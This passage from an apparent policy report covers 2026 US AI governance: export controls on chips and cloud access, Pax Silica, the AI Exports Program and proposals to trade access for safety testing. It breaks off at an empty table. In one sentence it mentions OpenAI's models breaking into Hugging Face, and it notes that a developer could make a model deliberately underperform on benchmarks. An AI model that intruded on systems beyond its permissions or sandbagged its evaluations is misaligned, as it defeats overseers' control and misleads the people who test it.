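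Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same argument at the Security Council the next day, using the phrase "globalist scheme of control". He welcomed international dialogue as long as it did not move towards global governance. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

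Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. That morning he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" The two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but Trump did not want to go further. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times.

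Kratsios appeals to sovereignty, a principle that rules out an American regulator for the world as firmly as a UN one, while Trump's reason, in his remark after the summit, is that the United States is ahead. A government that refuses cooperation because it is ahead might reconsider if its lead shrank, or might decide to impose rules on others while it still could, but a government that believed in Kratsios's principle would do neither.

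The Department of Justice is also a limited safeguard. It mostly acts after someone has broken a law, and no federal law yet requires a developer to test a frontier model. Prosecutors can charge people in other countries but usually cannot arrest them there without the local government's help.

In February, before the September speeches, Kratsios told an audience in Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He offered American technology instead, and said that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best available systems rather than waiting to build everything at home.

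### The AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program puts that offer into practice. Trump set it up by executive order in July 2025 to make the United States the world's main supplier of AI and reduce other countries' reliance on Chinese technology. Consortia of companies apply for government backing to sell a "full-stack" package, which must cover five layers: chips and data centres, data processing, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or finance.

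A Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions:

- American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- Americans must own and control at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package. For an open-weight model, an American company that deploys and supports it can meet this condition instead.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China.
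- A foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, only for its home country, and only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that this serves the American national interest.

In return, consortia may get diplomatic support, faster export licensing and help finding finance, but the notice guarantees none of these. The lead company must describe how the package protects privacy and security. The eligibility conditions do not require anyone to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

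Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 consortia, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reported.

Public money is unlikely to make the programme irresistible. IFP puts the combined funds of the two likely lenders at about $305 billion over six years, which also has to pay for energy, transport and other projects. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP also sees a conflict in the programme's purpose, because the United States wants countries to commit to American technology while it leads, but many of them want the technology without depending on its supplier. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to keep both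 the United States and China as suppliers.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Members agree to coordinate on economic security and depend less on vulnerable suppliers. A planned scheme called Pax Pass would also speed up shipments of AI supplies through Panama for partner countries, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

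By August, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. In it they promise to promote rules favourable to innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said at the launch that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Washington is therefore asking its partners for lighter regulation, whereas an enforcer of safety rules would ask for more.

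The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November comes closer to enforcement. In it, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and Singapore, agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure was a shared task. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms cooperation in enforcing the participants' own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration covers technologies whose theft would give hostile actors a military advantage or whose misuse could pose significant security risks. The participants plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience and one on "pro-innovation" policy.

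Some observers already call Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It has some of what Nordhaus thought a club needs, including benefits that members can share and deny to outsiders. But it lacks a common safety standard that a member could breach. A later government that wanted to enforce one could start with Pax Silica's members and working groups instead of building a new organisation.

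### Leading without policing

By the definitions used here, the administration leads in a narrow sense. It offers products on American terms and hopes that other countries will choose them. Most of the terms concern who owns, makes and ships the technology, so a country could meet them all and still run an untested model.

Washington does police one thing abroad, the diversion of chips to China. The Commerce Department's interim rule on rented chips, issued on the day it approved the export consortia, also extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department said these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration one day earlier. Perhaps the risk was real, but partners can see that Washington keeps the discretion to impose such requirements on them even after they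 join an American supply network.

### Rules or a free hand

Keeping that discretion lets a leader respond quickly to a new capability, change a rule that turns out badly, and make exceptions for friendly countries. Publishing a rule removes some of these options, but other countries then know what they must do to keep their supplies, so it is safer for them to depend on the leader.

In the earlier payoff table, the United States gets 6 if both states cut corners. Suppose policing a rule lowers its payoff by c, counting inspections, lost sales and retaliation. If it polices the rule and follows it too, it gets 10 − c, so it gains from the role whenever c is less than 4. If it exempts itself, it gets 12 − c, but other countries will then resist more, which makes c larger. Exempting itself is the better choice only if that resistance raises c by less than 2.

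The administration's statements imply that it would put different numbers in the table. If it expects to win an unrestricted race and values that outcome at 11 instead of 6, no rule that binds both sides can attract it, even if policing costs nothing. It might still want to hold China back while leaving American companies unrestricted, much as current chip policy appears to do, as long as this costs less than 1.

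So the choice depends on how much the lead is worth and how dangerous the race is. Trump describes the lead as large, but the published estimates put it at months rather than years. A lead also doesn't protect against accidents at home, such as the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The timing is better for setting rules than Trump's remark about leading suggests. The United States can ask for the most while other countries still need its chips and models, and IFP describes this opportunity as temporary. But nobody yet knows how to write a safety test that will still make sense in two years, so a leader that commits early may use up its influence on the wrong rule. A fixed review date would solve part of this problem.

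### Isolated, or ahead?

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the administration and its allies "lonely in their insistence" that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. At the UN that week, the Norwegian and Finnish initiative supported that description, as did a suggestion by Singapore's foreign minister to consider a UN convention on AI safeguards. Even Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control, although China did not sign the initiative either.

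The United States is less isolated than the speeches suggest. The National lists Norway, Finland and Singapore as members of Pax Silica. Their governments disagree with Washington about safety and have asked for international controls on frontier models, but they also want American chips, and they evidently see no contradiction in joining an American supply network that promotes light regulation.

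Defenders of the refusal say regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the country must not fall behind, though he also wants it to keep the ability to intervene. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government already works with developers on testing and helps coordinate repairs to software flaws, so it has no reason to pause development or accept new global structures.

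This is a good argument against rules that bind only American companies. It is much weaker against a rule that Washington also enforces abroad, because such a rule is meant to stop rivals from gaining an advantage. To reject that rule too, defenders of the administration's position need to show that enforcement would fail and only Americans would comply. They may be right, since foreign data centres are hard to inspect, but the administration has mostly argued from sovereignty and speed instead.

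### After the midterms

Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in the November elections, by WilmerHale's count. That is too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the administration keeps all the AI powers it had before the vote.

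Domestic rules are now more likely. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Some Democrats want to go much further. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Trump has since repeated that he is "100% in favor" of the technology.

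A standard like Cantwell's would give the United States the binding domestic rule it would need as an enforcer, but would not by itself commit it to enforcing anything abroad. The administration's foreign policy has not changed since the vote, and the San Francisco Declaration and the export consortia both followed within two weeks. National Law Review expects gridlock on many AI bills but better odds for bipartisan measures, including controls on chip exports.

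## What the United States could withhold: chips, cloud computing and models

The argument for a single enforcer assumes that one state has the means to enforce the rules, which is why better odds for a bill on chip exports matter. The United States can stop supplying a foreign laboratory with chips, the machines that make them, rented computing time and access to American models, though it cannot send in inspectors uninvited. The threat works only on a developer that needs these supplies and cannot soon replace them.

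### Along the supply chain

Most designers of AI chips are American. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. US export law applies directly to the American designers wherever they sell.

Cutting off a customer's supply of US chips has little effect at first, because its existing chips keep working for years. But the world's total stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's count. If that pace continued and a country's own stock stayed the same, its share of the total would fall to 30% of its original level after one year and 9% after two.

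Withholding the machines that make chips works more slowly, with effects that build up over years. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. American companies sell many of the other machines a chip factory needs, and ASML's machines contain American parts. A factory that loses its suppliers keeps the machines it has, but it struggles to get spare parts, expand or move to finer patterns.

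Almost every leading AI chip is made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. If TSMC or the memory makers refused to supply a chip designer, the designer would lose its next deliveries within months and have few other suppliers to turn to. The United States can restrict the foreign companies' sales through the law described below, but it needs some cooperation from their governments.

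The United States could cut off cloud computing and hosted models fastest, because the companies that provide them can lock out a customer in minutes. But the customer can often find a substitute almost as quickly, since the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one. Cutting off lithography equipment takes years to hurt the customer, but replacing the supplier takes even longer.

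### Licensing goods made abroad

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a licence for goods that never enter the country. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, it covers foreign-made products, even those with no American content, if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a factory whose essential equipment is American.

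Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a buyer in a third country. The rule applies if the factory relies on American machines or technology, the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, and its destination or buyer is named in the rule. The seller then needs a licence from Washington, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of American machines.

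The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has expanded the foreign direct product rule several times. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied it to foreign chipmaking tools bound for certain blacklisted companies. According to Mondaq, BIS at the same time added 140 entities to its blacklist (the Entity List) and marked 16 entities for this extra restriction.

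BIS also requires chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers, under a rule from January 2025 (BIS, 2025). They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. Designers based in countries that are not on a trusted list now need individual approval, which particularly affects Israeli companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

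In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members benefit from connecting where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (which they call the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank transfers. American officials obtained its data to trace terrorist money, and Western governments later had Iranian banks disconnected from it.

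The United States has mostly used its position in AI to cut off access (the "chokepoint effect"). Enforcing safety rules would depend at least as much on using that position to gather information (the "panopticon effect"), but sales records show only who bought computing power, not how the buyer trains or tests a model.

### Who has the computing power

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power differ because they measure different things. The United States hosted about three quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025 and China hosted 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a different Epoch dataset, which records who owns the chips, and puts China's share of the chips' electricity demand at around 11%. Measuring electricity probably overstates China's share of computing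 power, since less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of this compute is in other countries. Washington can give an American company orders about a data centre in Malaysia, but so can the Malaysian government. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5% and other countries 11%, which would leave the United States with more than two thirds.

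### The AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest the United States has come to licensing AI worldwide was a rule that President Biden's administration published five days before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country at all. It then relaxed this requirement for some destinations:

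- Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly buy chips for use there without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- China, Russia, 20 other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau remained almost entirely shut out.
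- All other countries could import chips up to a national cap.

The cap for 2025 through 2027 combined was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of how fast a chip computes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington security assurances.

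Data-centre companies that passed a security review could hold more chips. A company approved for one capped country could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 high-end chips there at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. A company from a partner country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, but could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

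The control on weights applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. A country that put its entire cap of 50,000 high-end chips into one cluster could have trained a model at that threshold in about two months. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 2 × 10^19 and reaches 10^26 in five million seconds, or 58 days. BIS expected the frontier to have advanced by then.

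The foreign direct product rule extended the control on model weights well beyond American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated advanced chips as major components of a plant and the weights as that plant's product. So if a French company had trained a model in France on Nvidia chips, American export law would have covered the weights. As a firm from a partner country, the company could have used an exception for many transfers.

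BIS excluded all open-weight models from the control because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time a better open-weight model appeared. Open models now trail the best closed ones by about three months, so the control would cover only the leading laboratories' advances since then. The rule added no limits on using American models through apps or programming interfaces.

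One of BIS's aims was to give experts time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before those models spread. But the conditions mostly governed where chips and weights could go and how well their holders had to guard them. A developer in a partner country could have met the conditions and still released a model without testing it for dangerous abilities.

Partners disliked the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a company in Poland or Portugal faced a cap that its German competitors did not, despite the EU's single market. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland also faced caps. Chip companies objected to losing sales.

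The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps were never tested. The administration argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

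### Eighteen months without a replacement

The administration had no new system ready. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that it formally removed the old rule only in November 2026, and that data centres meanwhile multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. By October, remote access supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, which cites work by the Institute for Progress.

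The replacement took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the same arithmetic as before, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what frontier training requires. But a Chinese company could still run finished models, since it could rent more than ten of the 64-chip set-ups recommended for Kimi K3 without reaching the limit.

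The rule also covers chips that customers already have. A foreign data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs an American licence even for chips it bought years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already doing so have until February to get a licence or drop those customers. If they do neither, they face fines, criminal charges or a place on the blacklist, according to Mint. The rule exempts computing that only ranks or recommends products and content, as shopping sites and social media do.

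The licence requirement for Singapore and the four other countries added in November applies to all customers, with an exception for American companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries already faced a licence requirement. The Commerce Department also warned that it might impose import restrictions in response to governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Washington is threatening a state over what companies on its territory do, which is much closer to policing than a ban on sales is.

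Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the administration kept one important part of the Diffusion Framework, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Because the administration dropped the licence requirement for model weights, Washington no longer has a general export control on frontier weights, but it can still act against particular models, as it did in June with two of Anthropic's.

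It is unclear whether the new rule would survive in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power did not count as an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when the rule came out.

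BIS now says some of this renting of computing power has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea, because the 2023 text did not mention rented computing and many companies had read it as allowing the practice. A company that followed official advice and later learns it was breaking the law will be slower to trust the next instructions.

### Selling to China and restricting it

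While Washington stopped China from renting advanced chips, it made some chips easier for China to buy. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell certain chips to China, instead of presuming refusal. Chips qualify if they stay below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and under a limit on memory speed, so Nvidia's H200 qualifies but its newest products do not. The government takes 25% of the proceeds, and the chips pass through the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

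Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released and Reuters reported. The Diffusion Framework would have allowed a country such as Poland about 50,000 over three years. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the approvals may include weaker chips and some of the sales may never have happened, but approving so many is still odd for a policy meant to keep China behind.

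Officials defend the sales as a way to stop Huawei from taking over the Chinese market. Critics such as Eric Hirschhorn, who held a senior Commerce Department post under President Obama, call them a mistake that trades security for commercial gain. The sales strengthen Chinese developers, but they also give Washington something to withhold. It can threaten to cut off a country that receives several hundred thousand American chips a year, which it could not do if the country received none. So far, Washington has not asked for safer models in return for the chips.

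China's government seems to have noticed the second effect. In January it told some technology companies it would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). It had also considered making them buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips.

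### Knowing where a chip is

How well a licence works depends on knowing where the chips go after delivery. Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build the chips into servers and sell them, often to buyers who resell them. The chips can therefore end up somewhere other than the address on the licence. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening and that no company could stop it alone, according to the German investors' article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

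For now the government relies heavily on the sellers, who must obtain evidence that a foreign data centre checks who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. This sensibly discourages sellers from remaining ignorant, but it won't catch a customer who lies well. Washington is also sending more export-control officers to its embassies, according to Mint. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which a host government can check far more easily than an American official can.

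Chips could also report their own location. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delays on the line can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, though checks near a border would need a nearby server and a fast connection.

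Nvidia announced on 30 November that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI computing power must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026), a small number compared with a world total equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. Nvidia runs the system, not the government.

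The Chip Security Act, a bill with versions in both chambers, would require location checks. The SIA (2026), the American chip industry's trade association, opposed it in March 2026, arguing that the technology was untested and could make foreign customers distrust American chips. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

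The industry's concern about trust is reasonable, since many foreigners see a chip that reports its location to an American company as a first step towards one that Washington can switch off. Its objection about feasibility is weaker now that Nvidia is requiring a similar tool itself. A bigger limitation for safety policy is that verifying a chip's location doesn't show how it is used, so somebody could train a dangerous model on a chip in Kuala Lumpur that is where it is supposed to be.

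### How the leverage wears out

Chinese suppliers are the most obvious way around American controls. Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. The article also cites an estimate that rented foreign chips would have supplied about half of the computing power China was due to add in 2027. If the November rule stays in force, it will soon reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers and give them even more reason to buy from Huawei. How quickly Huawei can meet that demand depends on its access to advanced manufacturing and memory, which older controls still restrict.

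Developers are also learning to build capable models with fewer resources. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Those benchmarks do not show that the two models are equal overall, but a smaller model needs less hardware to run and usually less to train. As methods improve, a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations covers fewer dangerous models, and an enforcer that lowers it to keep up has many more data centres to watch.

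Export controls also cannot recall weights that are already public, and the November limit leaves plenty of room to run them.

Using a chokepoint, or even threatening to, also encourages customers to look for alternatives. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance each year of losing supplies, at a cost of $1 billion, should be willing to pay up to $100 million a year to avoid that risk, perhaps by buying slower chips from another supplier. If many buyers do this, their spending funds a competitor that eventually makes the threat ineffective. Cutting off supplies only after a clear breach would worry only buyers who might commit one, but the sudden changes of the past two years have given every buyer a reason to insure itself.

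This suggests saving the threat for serious breaches. But if Chinese suppliers are going to catch up anyway, Washington will have little leverage later, which is a reason to use it soon. The better choice depends on how fast Huawei would improve without further pressure, and nobody can measure that.

### What Washington could see, punish or prevent

Chip controls work differently for each kind of breach. In the table, "punish" means cutting off supplies or blacklisting the company responsible.

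| Breach | See | Punish | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company rents thousands of restricted chips without a licence | Often, through sellers' checks and host governments | Yes | Largely, if data centres fear losing supplies |
| A company moves small batches of chips to a forbidden buyer | Sometimes | Yes, once it is found | Only in part |
| A developer secretly trains a very large model | The data centre, probably; the training, rarely | Yes, if it still needs American supplies | Only if it depends on chips that Washington can withhold |
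| A developer skips a required safety test | Usually only after release | Yes, if it still needs American supplies | Only if access depended on the test beforehand |
| A developer publishes dangerous weights | At once, but too late | Yes, but the copies remain | Only before publication |
| A criminal misuses published weights | Perhaps after an attack | Hardly, by these means | No |

The United States is best placed to enforce the chip rules themselves. It would be less able to enforce safety rules, because a developer can train and test a model without anything crossing a border. To check whether the tests took place, the United States would need reports from the developer, access to the model or on-site inspectors. A chip sale includes none of these unless the seller makes them a condition.

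American leverage also varies by country. French, Canadian or Emirati developers depend on chips that the United States can control, and would probably give way to a serious threat. But Chinese developers are the most likely to release the next dangerous open-weight model, and they have spent four years learning to manage with restricted, rented or Chinese-made chips. The United States can delay them and raise their costs, which may be worthwhile for the next few years. It could stop a particular Chinese model before release only if the developer still needed American-controlled computing power to finish it and US officials knew in time what the developer was building.

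## Proposals to trade access for compliance

A government that controls the sale of chips can ask buyers for safety tests in return. This is an example of conditional access, which means letting countries or companies have chips, models or entry to a market only if they follow the rules. Researchers proposed versions of it in 2023 and 2024, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic proposed their own in the summer of 2026.

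### How the trade works

Conditional access has five steps:

1. Set a standard.
2. Test models, or inspect countries, against it.
3. Certify those that pass.
4. Supply the certified and refuse the rest.
5. Review the certificates, because models and laws change.

Suppose the United States required every frontier model to pass a test of hacking ability before American data centres could host it. A developer in Paris that wanted to use those data centres would have to have its model tested, even if French law did not require it. If the developer sold the same model everywhere, its customers in Brazil would get a tested model too. The American rule would in practice take effect in France and Brazil, although neither country's legislature had voted for it.

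In the earlier worked example, a penalty deterred cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine was greater than the gain from cutting corners. Conditional access changes both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. The supplier doesn't have to discover that a developer skipped the test, because a developer without a certificate gets no access. Cheating on the test is harder to detect, for instance when a developer submits a weaker model than the one it releases. The penalty is also limited to what access is worth to the developer. If compliance costs 2, a developer will take the test when access is worth 5 but will forgo access when it is worth 1, however closely the supplier checks.

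The supplier also has to deliver the chips it promised. A developer that passes and still gets no chips, perhaps because of a tariff dispute, has no reason to take the next test.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would be certified if its oversight of civilian AI met international standards. The proposal draws on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

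*International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that certification could require countries to ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and to stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. Each new member would then have to restrict trade with the remaining outsiders, so staying outside would become more expensive as the group grew. Nordhaus's climate club relies on a similar penalty. But customs officers can't see whether an AI model helped to design a car. And if most companies use AI, the ban could cover almost everything an uncertified country sells.

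A certifier would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models they cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold.

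*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The United States and its allies could do this because, by O'Keefe's count, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

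An intergovernmental organisation would publish standards negotiated by its members, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors and other members would check compliance, and powerful members such as the United States would also use their intelligence services and diplomats. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

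Sharing benefits is meant to compensate countries for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe lists cheaper access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash as possible benefits. He warns that a country might collect the benefits and then leave the arrangement. That risk favours services over goods or cash, since a supplier can switch off access to a hosted model but can't easily get chips or money back.

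He acknowledges that governments may go easy on their own leading companies and may find it even harder to regulate AI they build themselves. He also notes that if China builds an independent chip industry, the agreement would be much weaker unless China joined.

Under both plans, the United States would be the most powerful member of a group rather than the only enforcer. Neither plan has led to the creation of an institution.

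### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders and several guests had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian, France. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke first among the company heads, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

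Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted it to cover structured access to frontier models and trade in chips and components that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which cites anonymous sources.

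An OpenAI official told reporters that Carney had compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The G20 created the board after the 2008 financial crisis. It coordinates national regulators and makes recommendations, but cannot force countries to adopt them. If the official's account is right, Carney was agreeing to American leadership of a body without enforcement powers.

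The lunch produced no binding commitments. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said participants hoped common standards would help secure continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor. They had reason to worry, because the US government had blocked foreigners from two Anthropic models five days earlier.

### Three designs from three companies

Altman proposed his forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would bring together governments and independent experts, analyse the risks of new models, and make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He also wanted it to restrain AI laboratories when they are under commercial pressure to race.

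Access to models is weaker leverage than access to chips. A country that refused Altman's terms could still run the best open-weight model. It would lose the newest abilities and the convenience of a hosted service, which may matter a lot to a bank but much less to a government that distrusts Washington.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a federal regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would undergo tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorise private organisations to do so. The government could then block or reverse a release. An Anthropic company page with the same title adds regular public reports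 on risk and would let states keep regulating matters such as child safety.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves, and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. He wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear, though each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

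In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes a Standards Body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The new body would likewise get most of its money from industry, and would test models together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories.

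At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could apply to models from any country, open or closed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Amodei and Hassabis define frontier models differently. Amodei uses computing power, which a regulator can estimate before training ends, but this threshold misses dangerous models that need less of it. Hassabis uses scores on regularly updated benchmarks, which measure ability more directly. But nobody can know a model's score until the model exists, and a developer could make it perform badly on purpose to stay below the threshold.

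| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who is bound | What is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
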